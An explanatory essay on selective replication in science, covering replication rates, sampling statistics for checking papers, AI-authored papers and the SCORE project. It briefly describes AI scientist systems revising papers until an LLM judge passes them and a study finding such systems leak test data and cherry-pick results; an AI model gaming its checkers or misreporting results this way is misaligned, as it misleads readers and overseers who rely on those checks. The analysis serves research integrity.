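# Selective replication as a check on science, and whether it can work for AI-authored papers

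## What it means to trust science on the strength of a few replications

Selective replication is the practice of repeating only some scientific studies. Every science works this way. Researchers publish far more findings than anyone repeats, and readers accept most of them on trust, partly because the ones that were repeated seemed to hold up. Since about 2010, psychologists, economists and others have measured how much their fields repeat and how often the results come out the same, and both figures have caused concern. AI systems that carry out research and write papers now renew that concern, since they can produce papers much faster than people can check them.

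### Replication, reproduction and robustness checks

Suppose a research team picks 100 of 200 pupils at random, texts them a weekly reminder to study, and reports that those pupils scored four points higher in the final exam than the other 100. A second team wants to know whether to believe the result.

The quickest check is to get the original spreadsheet, run the same analysis and see whether the result is still four points. This is a *reproduction*. It guards against coding mistakes, copying errors and bad record keeping. Even sceptical readers tend to assume these are absent, as Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*. A reproduction cannot show that reminders help anyone, because a result that arose by chance reproduces just as well as a true one. But it can expose errors in influential work. Hardwicke,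 Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical assessment of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices*, recall that a student checked the formulas in the original spreadsheet for "Growth in a Time of Debt" and found a serious error. That economics paper had influenced austerity policies around the world.

A *robustness check* keeps the data and changes the analysis. Perhaps the first team left out twelve pupils who had changed school during the year and did not adjust for earlier grades. Both choices are defensible, but so are the opposite ones. If the second team includes the twelve pupils, adjusts for earlier grades and finds that the four points shrink to one, the conclusion depended on how the first team handled its data. This happens often enough to matter. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), independent analysts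 reached the original conclusion in 74% of their re-analyses.

In a *replication*, the second team tests the same claim on new or independent data. It could recruit another 200 pupils and send the messages again, or it could use exam records from a different district that had already tried reminders. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) counts both as replications. Researchers call a replication direct if it stays as close as possible to the original methods, and conceptual if it changes them on purpose, for example by sending emails to university students. Of these checks, only replication tests whether the effect exists outside the first 200 pupils.

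Researchers do not use the terms "replication" and "reproduction" consistently. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* points out the confusion in a well-known project that replicated 100 psychology studies but had "reproducibility" in its title. *Do Economists Replicate?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) compares several rival vocabularies. In one of them, "reproduction" means drawing a new sample from the same population, which is a replication in the sense used here.

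"Replication rate" is also ambiguous, because authors use it for two different quantities. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, other researchers try to replicate ten of them, and six attempts support the original claim. *Replication coverage*, the share of papers that anyone tries to replicate, is 1%. The *replication success rate*, the share of attempts that support the original claim, is 60%. How much readers can infer from the 60% about the other 990 papers depends on how people chose the ten.

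### How much gets replicated

Most counts of replications start from a word search. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) back to 1900. About 1.6% of articles contained the word "replication". They read 500 of these and judged that 68% were actual replications. Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues (2018), in *The overall incidence of published replication studies in economics is minuscule*, searched titles and abstracts in the top 50 economics journals for words suggesting a replication, ranked the hits, and examined the 100 papers in each journal most likely to be replications. Kelly (2019), in *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution*, used a program to extract every sentence containing a form of "replicate"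 from the introductions and discussions of open-access papers in 160 journals. Lovellette (2026), in *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research*, updated an earlier review of five publication venues in computing education research.

Other researchers read random samples of articles. Iqbal, Wallach and colleagues (2016) did this for biomedicine in *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature*. Hardwicke and colleagues did it for the social sciences as a whole, and Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021) for psychology, in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*. The researchers also checked whether any later paper that cited an article claimed to replicate it, which measures coverage directly. A word search measures a related quantity, the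 share of papers that are themselves replications. The two can differ because several teams may replicate the same famous study.

| Field and period | Who counted | Papers that were replications | Papers that someone later tried to replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, from 1900 | Makel and colleagues | 1.07% | no count |
| Psychology, 2014–2017 | Hardwicke and colleagues | 10 of 188 (5%) | 1 of 183 |
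| Social sciences, 2014–2017 | Hardwicke and colleagues | 2 of 156 (1%) | none |
| Biomedicine, 2000–2014 | Iqbal and colleagues | 4 of 259 (1.5%) | 8 of 259, in part |
| Economics, 1974–2014 | Mueller-Langer and colleagues | 130 of 126,505 (0.1%) | no count |
| Ecology and evolution, to 2017 | Kelly | 9 of 38,730 (0.02%) | no count |
| Computing education, 2019–2025 | Lovellette | 63 of 2,516 (2.5%) | no count |

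Kelly also collected published figures for other fields: 0.13% in education, 0.1% in finance, 0% to 1.2% in marketing, and 8.4% in forecasting research. There is little sign of rapid growth, since the share in computing education had been 2.38% in the decade before.

Some of these numbers are certainly too low. Authors who repeat an earlier study do not always call it a replication, and databases hold few details of each article. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* re-examined the psychology figure by sampling 1,224 articles without first filtering them by a word search. Nearly 20% named replication as an aim, reported duplicating earlier methods or described re-examining earlier findings. Database searches miss more than 80% of the articles whose authors identify a replication. The forward-looking counts have a different weakness because they leave little time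 for replications to appear. The psychology articles had been out for a median of about three years when the team checked.

The replication rate depends even more on what counts as a replication. Ankel-Peters and colleagues compared three reviews of economics and found rates from 0.1% to 60%. The 60% comes from a review of 70 papers in one volume of the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, which counted any later paper that tested a closely related hypothesis. It counted a study of demand for a water-saving technology in India as a replication of a study of how pineapple farmers in Ghana learn from each other about fertiliser. A stricter review of development economics in ten top journals found that other researchers had replicated 6.2% of papers, or 12.5% of the randomised trials. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues counted only papers that directly challenge an earlier one and name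 it in the title or abstract, they found 259 among 29,682, or 0.9%. Loose retesting is therefore fairly common, but explicit attempts to find out whether a particular paper is right are rare almost everywhere.

### Why so little seemed to be enough

Low coverage is less alarming if the findings that matter get tested in other ways. Researchers who design an app around the study reminders, or a school system that adopts them, should notice if the reminders do nothing. A false finding that nobody builds on may never be corrected, but it does little harm. On this view, replication effort should go to influential work, and to some extent it does. Mueller-Langer and colleagues found that economists were more likely to replicate high-impact articles and articles by authors at leading institutions, although they were less likely to replicate articles in the top five journals.

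The other reasons for trust affect authors before they publish. An author who knows that a rival may ask for the data has a reason to be careful, even if such requests are rare. Scientists also depend on their reputations, so one exposed error can hurt them more than one extra paper helps. The sociologist Robert Merton called the general attitude "organized skepticism".

Researchers who fail to reproduce a result while building on it may never make the failure public. According to the think tank IFP, researchers who cannot recreate a highly cited result, especially students, often assume the mistake is their own and move on, and the next laboratory then repeats the effort. Public criticism may also do less harm to a paper than the case for selective replication assumes. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025), in *Is economics self-correcting?*, tracked the critical comments that the *American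 Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Hardly anyone cited the comments, and the original papers were cited as much as before, even where the comment had diagnosed a substantive problem.

These doubts became hard to ignore during the replication crisis, when researchers discovered, mostly in the 2010s, that many published findings did not hold up when independent teams repeated the studies. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported replications of 100 studies from three leading journals. As Alongi and Altoe (2026) recount in *The Quantification of Replicability*, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant effects (effects larger than chance alone would usually produce), but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were on average about half as large. A similar project in experimental economics confirmed 11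 of 18 findings, and the largest one in the social sciences, in 2026, confirmed about half. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the second study can also miss a real effect or differ in some way that matters. But the crisis did damage the belief that important findings fail visibly, because these papers were in prominent journals and it took organised projects to expose the problem. It also suggested that the fear of being checked was a weak deterrent. Investigators traced part of the trouble to practices such as trying many analyses and reporting the one that works, which researchers who expected a replication would have had good reason to avoid.

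### The comparison with a financial audit

We can call confidence in a whole body of work *sampling assurance* when it rests on checking only part of that work. Financial auditors rely on it. They pick a sample of the payments a company made in a year and trace each one back to the invoice, the contract and the bank statement. They also study the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing mistakes and theft, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also send it. If tests show that staff follow the rule, auditors can check a smaller sample of payments. The auditor then signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and regulators can punish the auditor, or investors can sue, if the work was careless.

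Published replications give science a sample of its findings, of a sort, but outside the large replication projects nobody selects that sample systematically. Researchers replicate what interests them, what they can afford and what will get them noticed. They are also not always independent of the original researchers. Makel and colleagues found that most published replications in psychology agreed with the original study, but that agreement was significantly less likely when the two papers had no author in common.

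Science has internal controls as well. Referees read papers before publication, some journals demand a *replication package* (the code and data that let others re-run the analysis), and some researchers preregister, which means filing their plan before the study begins. But the auditor's second step, testing whether the controls work before relying on them, is missing. Many papers also don't use the newer controls. In the psychology sample of Hardwicke and colleagues, 5 of 188 articles mentioned a preregistration, 4 had a statement that the data were available, and 1 shared its analysis script. Iqbal and colleagues found that none of 268 biomedical articles gave access to all its raw data. An auditor who found controls used this rarely at a company would refuse to sign off on its accounts. Economics has improved since, and its leading journals increasingly require data and code.

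Replication differs from a financial audit most in liability. Authors answer for their own papers and replicators for their replications, but nobody signs an opinion on a whole field's literature or is held liable if that opinion is wrong. The samples also differ in what they represent. One company's payments pass through the same few people and the same software, so a fault in one payment suggests there may be faults in others. Papers come from thousands of laboratories with their own practices, so a sound paper from one laboratory is weak evidence that another laboratory's papers are sound.

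### What a sample of replications is for

One use of replication is to estimate how much of a literature is wrong. This requires replicating enough papers, chosen at random or nearly so. The estimate describes the literature as a whole, so a reader can't use it to decide which of the unchecked papers to distrust.

Replication can also catch particular wrong papers before someone builds a policy or a treatment on them. Random checks that cover 1% of papers will miss about 99% of the wrong ones, so it makes more sense to check papers that are influential or look doubtful. But the results then can't be used to estimate how many of the unchecked papers are wrong. If checkers pick only suspicious papers and half of them fail, the failure rate among the rest could be almost anything.

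Replicating a sample of papers can also deter careless work, in principle even in papers that nobody will ever check. The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely a check is and on what happens to an author who fails it. If one paper in a thousand is replicated, as the economics count suggests, and replications are spread evenly, an author of fifty papers has about a 5% chance of facing even one in a whole career. Ankel-Peters and colleagues argue that data-sharing rules already improve conduct somewhat, but that strong incentives will come only when people regularly test the shared data. But they found that the share of comments on earlier papers in the *American Economic Review* has fallen for decades, to below 3%.

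### Papers written by AI

An *AI scientist system* is software built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, that goes from an idea through experiments to a finished paper with little human help. An *AI-authored paper* is one for which an AI system did most of the research and writing, whoever is named as the author. A paper whose human authors used a chatbot only to tidy their English is not AI-authored.

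Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, rejects the word "scientist" for these agents and argues that they cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The people who use them must therefore oversee the work, disclose the software's part in it and answer for the result. A program has no career to lose, so the prospect of a check can deter only the people who run it or the company that built it, and one person may now put out more papers than he or she could read with care. But AI-authored papers may suit auditing better than human ones do, because hundreds of them can come from the same version of the same system, much as a company's payments pass through the same accounts department. A fault found in a few is then a reason to look for it in all the others.

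## What a checked sample says about the papers nobody checked

Suppose checkers draw 100 papers at random from a collection of 10,000, with each paper equally likely to be chosen, and test each one they draw. Here, a paper is bad if it would fail the test and sound if it would pass. The test might be a replication, a reproduction or a comparison of the paper with its authors' files, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them. For now, we assume that the checkers never make a mistake.

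### From 100 papers to 10,000, and then to 100,000

Suppose 50 of the 100 papers fail, which is roughly what happened in the largest social science replication project. The best estimate is then that half of the whole collection is bad. A different random draw would have given a slightly different number, and the usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

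The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the share of checked papers that failed and *n* is the number checked. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a failure rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the margin of error is about ten points, and the collection probably holds between 4,000 and 6,000 bad papers.

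Now suppose that none of the 100 fail. The formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a sample of 100 can easily miss a rare problem. We can instead work out how many bad papers there could be before a clean sample became implausible. If a share *p* of the collection is bad, the chance that 100 random papers are all sound is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. A clean sample of 100 is thus compatible with up to 300 bad papers among the 10,000. Veterinarians have the same problem when declaring a herd free of an infection. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological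 approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test.

If the collection grows to 100,000 papers while the checkers can still manage only 100, the estimated rate is as precise as before, because neither calculation used the size of the collection. A correction for collection size exists, but it matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. But each percentage now represents ten times as many papers.

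| With 100 random checks | 10,000 papers | 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of bad papers if 50 fail | 50%, give or take 10 points | 50%, give or take 10 points |
| Bad papers that could remain if none fail | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| Chance of a check for any one paper | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bad papers caught if half are bad | 50 of 5,000 | 50 of 50,000 |

Checking the same number of papers gives about as good an estimate of a literature's reliability when the literature grows, just as pollsters can interview about as many people in a large country as in a small one. But it becomes much less effective at catching bad papers before others build on them, since it now leaves 49,950 in circulation instead of 4,950.

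Deterrence also weakens as coverage falls. Suppose cutting a corner saves an author one day of work. If checks reach 1% of papers, the risk outweighs the saving only when failing a check sets the author back more than 100 days. At 0.1%, it has to be more than 1,000 days. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between being right and looking right. The chance that reviewers verify a claim is their capacity divided by the work that all the claims demand, and the paper proves that authors put less effort into being right as this chance falls. That effort can reach zero if the reward for looking right is large enough. In the model's equation, however, this reward depends on the chance of escaping verification, which only rises from 99% to 99.9% when coverage drops from 1% to 0.1%. In this model,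 then, most of the damage to incentives has already happened by the time coverage falls to 1%. A punishment for failing a check would make the difference between 1% and 0.1% important, but the model doesn't include one.

A simulation that did include punishment gave a more hopeful result. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 laboratories in which those that published most were the most likely to found new laboratories with the same habits. Without audits, nearly every run ended with all the laboratories doing the sloppiest work possible. Random audits covering 1.35% of papers prevented this in 71% of runs, and audits covering 1.94% prevented it in 95%. The auditors examined a laboratory's whole record of at least 50 papers and closed about one laboratory in three. But most of the benefit came from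 extra effort by audited laboratories and their related laboratories, which Barnett and colleagues assumed when they built the simulation. Auditing 1.94% of a collection of 100,000 papers would also mean checking 1,940 papers.

### Why a pass can mean less as the work grows

A reader may care less about the failure rate than about what to believe once something has passed. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analysed this for a single AI-generated document. A reviewer picks *b* of its *n* claims at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. Before the check, there is a probability *p* that the document is reliable, meaning that every claim is true. Otherwise it contains *f* false claims. A reliable document always passes, and a faulty one passes if the reviewer happens to miss every false claim. The chance of that is the *bad-pass probability*:

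q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims out of *n*, and the top of the fraction counts the choices that avoid all the false ones. The *predictive value of a pass*, the probability that a document is reliable given that it passed, then follows from Bayes' rule:

predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If a reviewer checks five of a document's ten claims, there are 252 ways to choose the five. If two claims are false, 56 of these choices miss both, so *q* is 0.22. Among 100 such documents, half of them reliable and half with two false claims, all 50 reliable ones pass and so do about 11 of the faulty ones, so 50 of 61 passes, or 82%, are deserved. If every document has 80 claims instead, with still two false claims in each faulty one and five checks per document, about 44 of the 50 faulty documents pass, and only 50 of 94 passes, or 53%, are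 deserved. A reader learns almost nothing from a pass in that case, since half the documents were reliable to begin with. But the pass rate has risen from 61% to 94%, and someone who watched only that rate might conclude that quality was improving.

This always happens when *n* grows and *f* does not. The bad-pass probability is a product of *b* factors, each the chance that the next check misses after all the earlier ones have missed. After *j* checks have found nothing, *n* − *j* claims remain and *f* of them are false, so the next factor is 1 − *f*/(*n* − *j*). As *n* grows, every factor moves closer to 1, and so does their product. The bad-pass probability is in the denominator of the predictive value, so the predictive value falls towards *p*, the reader's belief before the check.

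The formulas also give the number of checks needed for a chosen level of trust. If a document is equally likely to have no false claims or two, a reviewer who wants a pass to be right 80% of the time must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90%, the reviewer must check 7 and 53. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the length of the document. How much trust to demand depends on the stakes. Someone who would lose four times as much by accepting a faulty document as they would gain by accepting a reliable one should insist on at least 80%.

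Bańka and Chudziak also simulated audits on documents they assembled from a public dataset of true and false claims, and the results closely matched the formulas. Because they built the documents to fit the model and used the dataset's labels in place of a fallible reviewer, the match confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real documents.

The predictive value drops sharply with length only when the errors are few and fixed in number. When Bańka and Chudziak made one claim in five false at every length, it fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. It would never fall below 0.75, however long the document, because the chance that five random checks miss every false claim never exceeds about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

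The fixed-error case fits a single AI-authored paper quite well, but a batch of papers less well. An AI scientist system can surround two wrong numbers with dozens of correct tables almost effortlessly, while the referee has no more time than before. One false step can invalidate a proof, so it makes sense to call a document faulty if it contains any false claim. But nobody expects 10,000 papers to include no bad ones, so the useful question about a batch is how many are bad. A batch that grows because the same process keeps running will normally gain bad papers as well as sound ones. If 5% of papers are bad, 100 random checks will all come out clean only 0.6% of the time, whether the batch holds 10,000 papers or 100,000.

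If the danger lies in a few exceptional papers, such as two fabricated drug trials, the number of errors can stay small and fixed even as the batch grows. A random sample of 100 papers misses both trials 98% of the time in a batch of 10,000 and 99.8% of the time in a batch of 100,000.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Real checkers overlook faults and raise false alarms. A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of bad papers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound papers that it passes. If both are known, a standard formula, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect disease tests, recovers the true share of bad papers from the share that failed:

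true share = (share that failed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to *LLM judges*, large language models that grade the work of people or other models. In their running example, the judge rejects 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones. If a checker with those rates tests the 100 papers and 50 fail, the corrected estimate is (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.67, so about two thirds of the papers are bad. At low failure rates, the correction lowers the estimate instead. If only ten papers fail, the estimate is zero, because this checker would wrongly fail ten out of 100 sound papers.

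Correcting the estimate by dividing by 0.6 also widens the margin of error, from 10 points to about 16. Somebody also has to measure the checker's sensitivity and specificity on papers whose quality is already known. If they use 50 bad papers and 50 sound ones, the margin grows to about 22 points, and the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 89%. Missed faults also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. If people investigate every flag and find no real faults, but the checker misses 30% of bad papers, the upper bound rises from 3% to 3% / 0.7, or about 4.3%, which is 430 papers in 10,000.

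Researchers have only partly measured the accuracy of AI checkers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems and configurations. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Every one missed the same seven errors, which Litvak had made by deleting information, such as a statement that the paper reported all its measures. A checker with an average sensitivity of 71% can therefore have a sensitivity near zero for one kind of error, and the formula gives a wrong estimate if that kind is more common in real papers than in the test. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the specificity is unknown. Checkers also disagree with one another. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a second judge passed twice as many AI-written papers as the first.

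The correction is safe only if the checker performs equally well on everything it checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper make similar points. The researchers measured the judge's sensitivity (0.87) and specificity (0.97) on 164 pairs of comments and assumed that both held for 65,704 pairs. That may be reasonable for uniform material. But in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark two language models' biology answers and calculated its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. At 0.09, the formula magnifies every sampling error more than tenfold. In another case, Fiedler found that using the same correction for two models confidently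 ranked the worse one first. A checker calibrated on one AI system's papers may therefore give badly wrong figures for another's.

### Shared errors

Twenty pupils from one class tell a researcher less about a country's schools than twenty pupils from twenty classes, because classmates share a teacher. Papers that come from the same AI model may resemble each other in a similar way. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

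design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where *m* is the number of papers from each model and ρ (rho) is the correlation between papers from the same model. It is 0 if they are no more alike than papers from different models and 1 if they all pass or fail together. Dividing the number of checked papers by the design effect gives the number of independent papers they are worth.

Suppose the 100 checked papers came from five models, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each model. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, so the 100 papers give as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to about 21. Checking more papers from the same five models would add little, since even an unlimited number would give only as much information as 25 independent papers. Spreading the 100 checks evenly over 50 models would raise the equivalent to 83.

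This loss depends on how readers use the sample. If all 10,000 papers came from those five models and the checkers drew 100 of them at random, the ordinary ten-point margin still holds for the 10,000, however alike the papers are. The effective sample size falls to 21 when readers use the sample to judge models that the checkers didn't sample, including the next versions of those five, as readers of AI-authored papers will usually want to do.

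A correlation of 0.2 is at the upper end of what education researchers usually see. The closest measurements for AI compare models answering the same questions, which is related to, but different from, how alike two papers by one model are. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read verdicts on true and false statements from the internal states of 15 models. Errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. More capable models may be worse in this respect, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were also more correlated.

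Shared errors affect the checkers as well as the papers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and by the same design-effect calculation the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Approval from several AI checkers is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) similarly warns that AI systems replicating AI findings can repeat a shared mistake and seem to confirm it independently, because they draw on the same literature, which omits unpublished null results.

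Correlation can help the checkers once they find something wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for the chance that two models make the same error, and it works equally well for two papers from one system:

chance that both are bad = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When faults are uncommon, a failed check changes the estimate for neighbouring papers much more than a pass does. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being bad and the correlation between two papers is 0.2. Both are then bad 2.8% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. If the first turns out to be bad, the chance that the second is bad rises from 10% to 28%. If the first is sound, that chance falls only to 8%.

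The gain can be even larger if the checkers know what caused the failure. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source AI scientist systems for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking the best-looking result after seeing them all. They found several of these. If one system wrote 2,000 papers, a checker who finds such a fault in one of them can search the logs of the other 1,999 for it all at once.

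Shared errors also weaken plans that rely on a small sample to reveal a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), for instance, calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure, but it assumes that failures are independent.

### Other assumptions that AI-authored papers strain

Random selection requires a complete list of AI-authored papers, and none exists because authors do not always disclose what a model did. Checkers are likely to end up with papers that someone has labelled, that come with code, or that already look suspicious. Suppose half of the 10,000 papers are bad, and checkers are one and a half times as likely to pick a bad paper as a sound one. About 60 of their 100 papers will fail, and their estimate of the share of bad papers will be ten percentage points too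 high.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, showed how much damage such a preference does. The error of a sample average is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

where *N* is the size of the collection, σ is the spread of the outcome (0.5 when half the papers are bad), and ρ is now the correlation between being selected and being bad. In the example ρ is only 0.02, too small for anyone to notice. Yet the 100 papers are worth no more than 25 random ones, because a random sample of 25 would typically be off by ten points too. Checking 1,000 papers with the same preference would narrow the margin of error around what is still nearly the same wrong number. And if the correlation stayed at 0.02 in a collection of 100,000, the error would reach 32 points. Meng calculated that a very large set of survey responses about the 2016 US presidential election was worth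 about 400 random ones, a loss of 99.98%.

Sampling also assumes that the process behind the papers stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, sometimes without changing the name. Providers can redirect several of the model names in Litvak's test to a newer version at any time. Suppose a new version wrote the last 1,000 of the 10,000 papers. A random sample of 100 will include about ten of them, and even if all ten are sound, up to 26% of the new version's papers could be bad. Each new version therefore needs its own sample. If the checker is an AI model, its sensitivity and specificity also need to be measured again for each new version.

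Finally, the formulas leave out how authors respond to the check. Random selection stops them from preparing only the papers they expect someone to examine, but they can still learn what the test measures, and an AI scientist system can revise a paper repeatedly until a known LLM judge passes it. In the earlier collection, where two thirds of the papers are bad, the share that fail drops from 50% to 30% if authors learn to hide faults well enough to lower the checker's sensitivity from 0.7 to 0.4. A researcher who corrects that 30% with the old sensitivity will conclude that only a third of the papers are bad, although their quality hasn't changed.

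Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model what happens when reviewers adapt as well, in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick signals of quality. The more reviewers rely on quick signals, the more authors gain by writing for them. If this produces more submissions, reviewers have less time for each one and rely on quick signals even more. Under some conditions the community settles into one of two stable states, and in the bad one no author or reviewer gains by changing alone. Careful audits can reverse the cycle, and even a temporary programme can have a lasting effect if it changes enough people's behaviour to cross the threshold between the two states. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it cannot show how close any real field is to that threshold.

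### Vouching for a batch and vouching for one paper

Manufacturers were using samples to vouch for goods well before replication became a concern. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, describes how the American military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to use. The sample was used to decide whether to accept an entire lot, and a buyer who accepts a lot has to tolerate some defective items. The standards organisation ASTM states in its guidance on inspecting coated products that the quality of the articles nobody inspected is not known.

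A researcher who combines 500 papers in one analysis is in the same position as the army, and can accept a known share of bad papers and allow for it in the result. A doctor who is about to change a patient's treatment because of one paper needs to know whether that particular paper is sound. If a clean sample has shown that at most 3% of a batch is bad, any paper in it is probably sound, but the doctor still doesn't know whether this one is.

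Checking the paper itself helps, though perhaps less than the doctor would hope. In the earlier batch, two thirds of the papers are bad, so an unchecked paper has a 33% chance of being sound. The checker flags 70% of bad papers and passes 90% of sound ones. Of 300 papers, it would pass 90 of the 100 sound ones and 60 of the 200 bad ones, so a paper that passes has a 60% chance of being sound. The pass also covers only what the checker examined. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that when software checks AI-produced results, a pass certifies the proof or program it checked, which may differ from the claim the author makes in words.

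## SCORE: replicating 164 of 3,900 social science papers

Large replication projects began in psychology. *Good science is reproducible science*, from Science in the Classroom, explains that after reports of faked data and of findings that other laboratories could not repeat, psychologists wanted to know whether a few researchers or the whole field was at fault. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, which had a 36% success rate, was meant to find out. The journalist Zimmer (2026) gives the figure as 39% in the *New York Times*. Both numbers are right, because 39% is the share that the replicating teams themselves judged successful.

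Five laboratories later repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. According to the magazine Orbiter, 13 of them (62%) gave results consistent with the original. Brian Nosek, who had helped lead the psychology project, also worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results were replicated.

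Most of these projects stayed within one discipline, and their samples were small. If the 21 experiments were a random sample from a larger literature, the margin of error would be about 21 points, so the true rate could be between 41% and 83%. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) drew a larger sample from many social sciences. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it because it wanted a way to score the credibility of research claims, and needed replications to test software that tried to predict which papers would hold up. The project started in 2019 and involved 865 researchers. Its main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

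### How 3,900 papers became 164

The organisers first chose 62 journals by nomination and informal review, not at random, looking for respected journals that published plenty of quantitative research. They then drew papers at random within each journal and year from the roughly 30,000 articles these journals published between 2009 and 2018. According to Miske and colleagues, who ran SCORE's reproduction study, trained coders read each paper and kept it if a statistically significant result supported a claim in its abstract. Otherwise, the coders drew another paper from the same journal and year. The first phase collected 3,000 papers, and the second brought the total to 3,900.

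The organisers then cut the list to 1,500 candidates for replication. They picked 600 of the first 3,000 papers at random and kept all 900 from the second phase.

Up to this point, selection among the eligible papers from the 62 journals had been random. But a replication needs a team with the right expertise, enough money and enough time. Teams began drafting preregistration plans for 198 of the 1,500 papers and completed replications of 164. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which reports the replications, names feasibility as the main source of selection.

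As a result, psychology's share of the papers grew from a quarter to more than a third, while the shares of education and political science shrank.

| Discipline | Share of the 3,900 papers | Share of the 164 replicated papers | Replication success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 19.6% | 22.0% | 47.2% |
| Economics | 17.3% | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Education | 11.4% | 7.9% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 14.1% | 9.1% | 52.0% |
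| Psychology | 24.4% | 35.4% | 49.0% |
| Sociology | 13.2% | 11.0% | 51.1% |

This shift had little effect on the overall estimate, because the larger disciplines had similar success rates. Weighting each discipline's success rate by its share of the original 3,900 papers gives an overall rate of 49.8%, compared with the 49.3% that SCORE reported. The high rate in education comes from only 13 papers.

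Selection within disciplines could matter much more, and nobody can correct for it in the same way. A cheap online experiment is easier to repeat than a study that followed families for ten years, and may be more or less likely to replicate. Even the mild one-and-a-half-fold preference discussed earlier would put the true success rate among the candidates at 39%, instead of the measured 49%, if it favored papers that replicate, or at 59% if it favored papers that don't.

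One comparison suggests that the bias was not large. Teams completed replications for 23% of the candidates from the first phase (139 of 600) but only 3% of those from the second (25 of 900). If teams had strongly favoured papers that were likely to fail, or likely to succeed, the two groups' success rates would probably differ, but they were almost the same, at 49.5% and 48.0%. The second rate has a margin of error of about 20 points, however, so the comparison can rule out only a very large difference.

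### What the replications found

Teams used the original materials where they could get them. An independent editor sent each plan to reviewers, including at least one original author if any agreed, and the team preregistered the approved version. Teams collected new data for 98 papers and used existing independent data for the other 66. The success rates were similar, at 47.8% with new data and 51.4% with existing data.

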